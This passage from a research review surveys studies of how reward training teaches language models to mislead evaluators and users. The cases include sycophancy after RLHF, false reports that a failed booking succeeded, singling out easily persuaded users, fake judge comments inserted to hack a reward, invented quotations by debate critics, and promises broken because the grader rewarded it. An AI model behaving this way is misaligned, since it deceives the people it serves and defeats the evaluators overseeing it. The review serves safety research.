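Correctness barely improved, so training made the evaluators more likely to approve outputs and less accurate in judging them. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so carelessness doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, defended wrong answers more consistently, and wrote tangled programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests.

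Evaluators also reported their confidence, and on the reading task they more often expressed full confidence in wrong answers. But the payment scheme discouraged them from reporting 50%, so these numbers aren't reliable probabilities and can't be used to calculate information gain.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined that paper's code and found serious problems with the training. The reward model never received the passage, so it could only judge whether an argument sounded good. The policy received a passage cut so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, according to a check with GPT-4o. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

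They then changed the setup for the general reward model by using a newer language model, having it reason step by step, and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

Chandna and colleagues blame the missing text for the original result. But when they cut the text again in a control experiment and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The missing text therefore doesn't explain the whole difference.

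Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although the original code had also cut short about a third of the programming prompts. The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had also lacked the full story. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other sources of information. The finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these models still holds, but it is weak evidence about RLHF with a reward model that is given the full prompt.

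*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that ratings and misleading language both increased after RLHF. More than 80% of responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words increased by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. These figures measure ratings and wording, so they don't show whether evaluators' beliefs became less accurate.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows theoretically that such training makes a model agree more with false claims when agreeing responses are overrepresented among the original model's highest-scoring responses. For example, if a model agrees with a user's mistake in 40% of its responses but in 60% of its highest-scoring ones, training toward high scores will make it agree more often, even if the reward model correctly prefers honesty in many individual cases.

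### Training on users' ratings

Developers can also train a model directly on user feedback, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their tests. They then repeatedly collected conversations, had the simulated users rate them, and trained the model on the ratings.

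Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. But the model earned good ratings in different ways on different tasks, and it did not always need to change a user's beliefs to do so.

- When a booking failed, the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to steer the user away from booking at all. A false report of success earned a good rating because the user believed it.
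- When users described personal problems or political views, the model learned to support what they already wanted or thought. It could earn a good rating without moving their beliefs.
- When users were unsure about a risky decision, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. More of the simulated users then chose the harmful option.

In another experiment, only some users rewarded harmful support. Their background descriptions hinted that they were easily convinced, while other users' descriptions suggested independence. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them and behaved normally with the rest. Averaging evaluation results over all users could easily hide this.

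The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples during training improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harmful behavior. Using a judge model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users so that harmful replies could earn good ratings, and they describe the setup for risky decisions as unrealistic, so the results can't be used to estimate how many real people would reward such replies. But they show that ordinary training can teach a model to identify a small group of users who would, if the conversation contains clues about who they are.

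### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

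OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favor agreeable answers. A feature that remembered earlier conversations may have made sycophancy worse in some cases. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. It did not publish an experiment separating these causes.

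Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results.

The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the reward used. If users rate agreeable answers too highly during training, they will probably do the same in a trial.

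The ratings rewarded answers that users liked, not answers that made them more certain, so they only resemble a certainty reward. OpenAI did not report whether users' beliefs changed or became less accurate. The clearest mistaken belief was OpenAI's conclusion from the ratings that the update was an improvement.

### Whether recommender systems make people predictable

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products to show someone, and they too learn from the person's reactions. One concern is that they earn more clicks by making people easier to predict, much like the agent that pinned a jumping ball in a corner.

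A reward for clicks does not directly reward predictability, since someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable but produces no reward. A system could still benefit from strengthening one of a person's interests. If someone clicks on half of all sports videos and half of all cooking videos, each recommendation gets 0.5 clicks on average, and there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether they will click. If watching sports makes them click on 90% of sports videos, the system can average 0.9 clicks per recommendation by recommending sports, and the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits.

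But more clicks and better predictions can't show that a recommender system changed someone, because the same improvement can occur when the person stays the same. Suppose someone always clicked on 90% of sports videos and 10% of cooking videos, and the system at first chose between the two at random. Its recommendations would get 0.5 clicks each on average, then 0.9 once it had learned to show only sports.

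Williams and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They point out that developers train recommender systems much as one might train a chatbot on user feedback, either by repeatedly deploying and retraining them or by using simulated users. Their simulations show that a policy trained on users' reactions can change what users do, which supports the concern. But the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, and they didn't measure whether those users became more predictable.

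A direct test of whether an optimized feed changes people's behavior would randomly assign them to that feed or a comparison feed, then offer everyone the same new choices. A separate predictor would need equal amounts of data on both groups. If it predicted the optimized-feed group's choices better, the feed probably changed their behavior, because having more data on that group could not explain the difference.

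### Debaters rewarded for a judge's confidence

Debate training rewards a policy for an observer's belief more directly. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a judge decides between them. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) rewarded each debater with the judge's final confidence in its assigned answer. This differs from a certainty reward because a debater earns nothing when the judge becomes certain of the opponent's answer.

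The questions were about short stories that the debaters could read but the judge could see only in quotations. The debaters were versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned to state its confidence more accurately. Before fine-tuning, it had agreed with a lone advocate 72% of the time, although the advocate was right only half the time.

Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points on 433 questions. The researchers also trained a "consultant", which argued without an opponent for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. After training, the consultant convinced the judge in 50% of cases, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

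A simple model suggests why an opponent helps. Suppose the judge's log-odds for answer A over answer B are

$$(e_A-e_B)+(t_A-t_B),$$

where $e$ is the strength of the evidence each side presents and $t$ is the effect of persuasive tricks. If both debaters use the same trick equally well, the second difference is zero and only the evidence matters. A consultant has no opponent to cancel its tricks, so it can raise the judge's confidence in a wrong answer as easily as in a right one. The cancellation fails if a trick works better for the false side.

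The debaters' behavior fits this explanation. Over training they quoted 96% more words from the stories, while the consultants quoted 70% fewer, though the consultants' change was barely significant. The researchers also tested both on GPT-4o, a judge that neither had trained against. Success with the original judge correlated with success with GPT-4o at 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants may have learned tricks that worked mainly on the original judge.

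Arnesen and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the arguments to find out which part of a debate mattered. The table shows the judge's average accuracy over all of training.

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants in separate sessions, with the results averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the benefit came from seeing evidence for both answers. Rebuttals seemed to add little, since debates with only one round of speeches were just as accurate. The debaters' main advantage was that they could read the story, so the result may not carry over to cases where the judge has all the information but can't follow the reasoning.

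### A critic opposing the policy

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with a weaker frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human evaluator. The judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The trained model's reward was the share of favorable votes, which is close to the judge's confidence that the answer was right. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

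Without an opponent, the reward kept rising after accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. The policy learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned one minus the policy's reward. The judge's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones stayed stable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for training on true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the gain in peak accuracy because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

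This worked only when the researchers limited the length of the critic's objections. In early experiments without a limit, the objections grew longer and longer, the judge accepted them, and the critic soon won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment in which critics won with spurious objections, even though the solutions became more accurate.

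With a weaker judge, the critic bluffed and invented quotations. Letting the policy reply made the judge more reliable and nearly restored the accuracy seen with the stronger judge. The policy's replies were also manipulative, using capital letters and accusations, so the improvement did not come from good arguments alone.

In a separate experiment, the researchers used the answer key to train the critic. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong, but made slow progress when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change.

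### Which judges benefit from a debate

Experiments without training help explain when a critic is useful. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge could see the full problem and the proposed answer. Adding a critic improved its verdicts in three pairs and made no difference in the other two.

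In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objections instead of checking them. Because these two conditions held or failed together, the experiment can't show how much each matters. Elasky and colleagues also caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

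The benefit came mainly from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. In the successful pairs, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected hardly changed. Wen and colleagues' training made the acceptance of wrong answers more common, and in training this error rewards flawed work.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected 507 human judgements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single advocate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

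The participants who read debates started below chance, so they had more room to improve than those who heard one advocate. They were still wrong more than 40% of the time afterwards. Their accuracy on a related topic that was not debated rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper describes this as a transfer of the benefit, but the increase was far from statistically significant.

Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. Combining the verdicts of several judges helped with human judges but not with model judges. In groups of similar model judges, those in the minority were more likely to give up a correct view than a wrong one. Carro and colleagues did not train the debaters, so their results don't show whether the gains would last if a policy learned to exploit the judges.

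### Searching for surprising hypotheses

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward much closer to information gain. Its automated discovery system, also called AutoDS, explores datasets without a research question. Language models propose a hypothesis, write a program to test it and interpret the result. The system then favors lines of inquiry that have changed a language model's belief.

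To measure the belief, the system asks GPT-4o several times whether the hypothesis is true, before and after showing it the result. For example, GPT-4o might say "true" in eight of ten answers before seeing the result and in one of ten afterward. The formula adds one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false", so the initial probability is 9/12, or 0.75. It then combines the old and new answers, which gives 10/22, or about 0.45. The probability has crossed 0.5, so the search earns a reward of 1.

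If GPT-4o had said "true" nine times before and twice afterward, the probability would have fallen from 0.83 to 0.55. The search would earn nothing, even though GPT-4o would now reject the hypothesis in eight of ten answers. The reward therefore counts changes of mind, as the formula defines them, rather than summing bits of information, and it does not require the new belief to be more accurate.

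On 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses each, the system found 5–29% more surprising results than other search methods. Agarwal and colleagues then asked people with graduate training in science or engineering to judge results from four of the datasets. They found 67% of the results surprising. When the search instead rewarded hypotheses that GPT-4o directly called surprising, interesting or useful, the figures were 11%, 15% and 21%. (The paper also splits the 67% by how familiar the judges were with the subject. All three of those figures are between 62% and 66%, so the overall figure is probably a little high or uses a different average.)

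The model's surprise often matched people's in the human check, but that doesn't mean the findings were true. Reviewers approved the design and implementation of about 98% of a sample of tests, but a correct analysis can still find a chance pattern. A search that tries 500 hypotheses on one dataset and keeps the surprising results is especially likely to collect such patterns, which would surprise people as well. Testing the findings on new data would be a better check.

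The estimator can also be gamed because it has no memory of earlier results. GPT-4o's initial belief is based on the hypothesis alone, so a reworded version of an old finding can count as surprising again. Repeats can earn rewards and use up the budget during the search because the system removes duplicates only after it ends. The language models aren't trained on these rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly a trained policy would exploit this weakness.

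### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

A policy may also have beliefs about the estimator. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether those beliefs affect what a model does. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded completing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty, while the other reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same task and compared their choices.

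They fine-tuned the models instead of stating the preferences in a prompt because a model might not believe the prompt or might recognize it as a test. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during capabilities training, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job.

| Stage of o3's training | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
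|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later model's choices depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward, even when company leaders wanted the opposite. Before reading any documents, it already broke its promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior.

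A broader test used harmless programming style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Across 14 evaluations, the models became more likely to follow the grader's preferences as training continued. Their responses to disagreements between other authorities changed much less, so they had not simply become more responsive to the documents. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that encouraged cheating on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

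This experiment did not use a reward for information or certainty, and it changed the policy's beliefs instead of the observer's. It is still relevant to both kinds of reward because a model that acts on what it thinks a grader wants could also act on what it thinks would convince the grader. Højmark and colleagues did not test this possibility.

The same sensitivity may be useful in training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives a model labels that describe how strict its evaluator is. With this method, the model agreed with 21.6% of false claims, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training and 47.6% with shuffled labels. Agreement rose again when the labels implied a more permissive evaluator. Results varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 15.8 percentage points).
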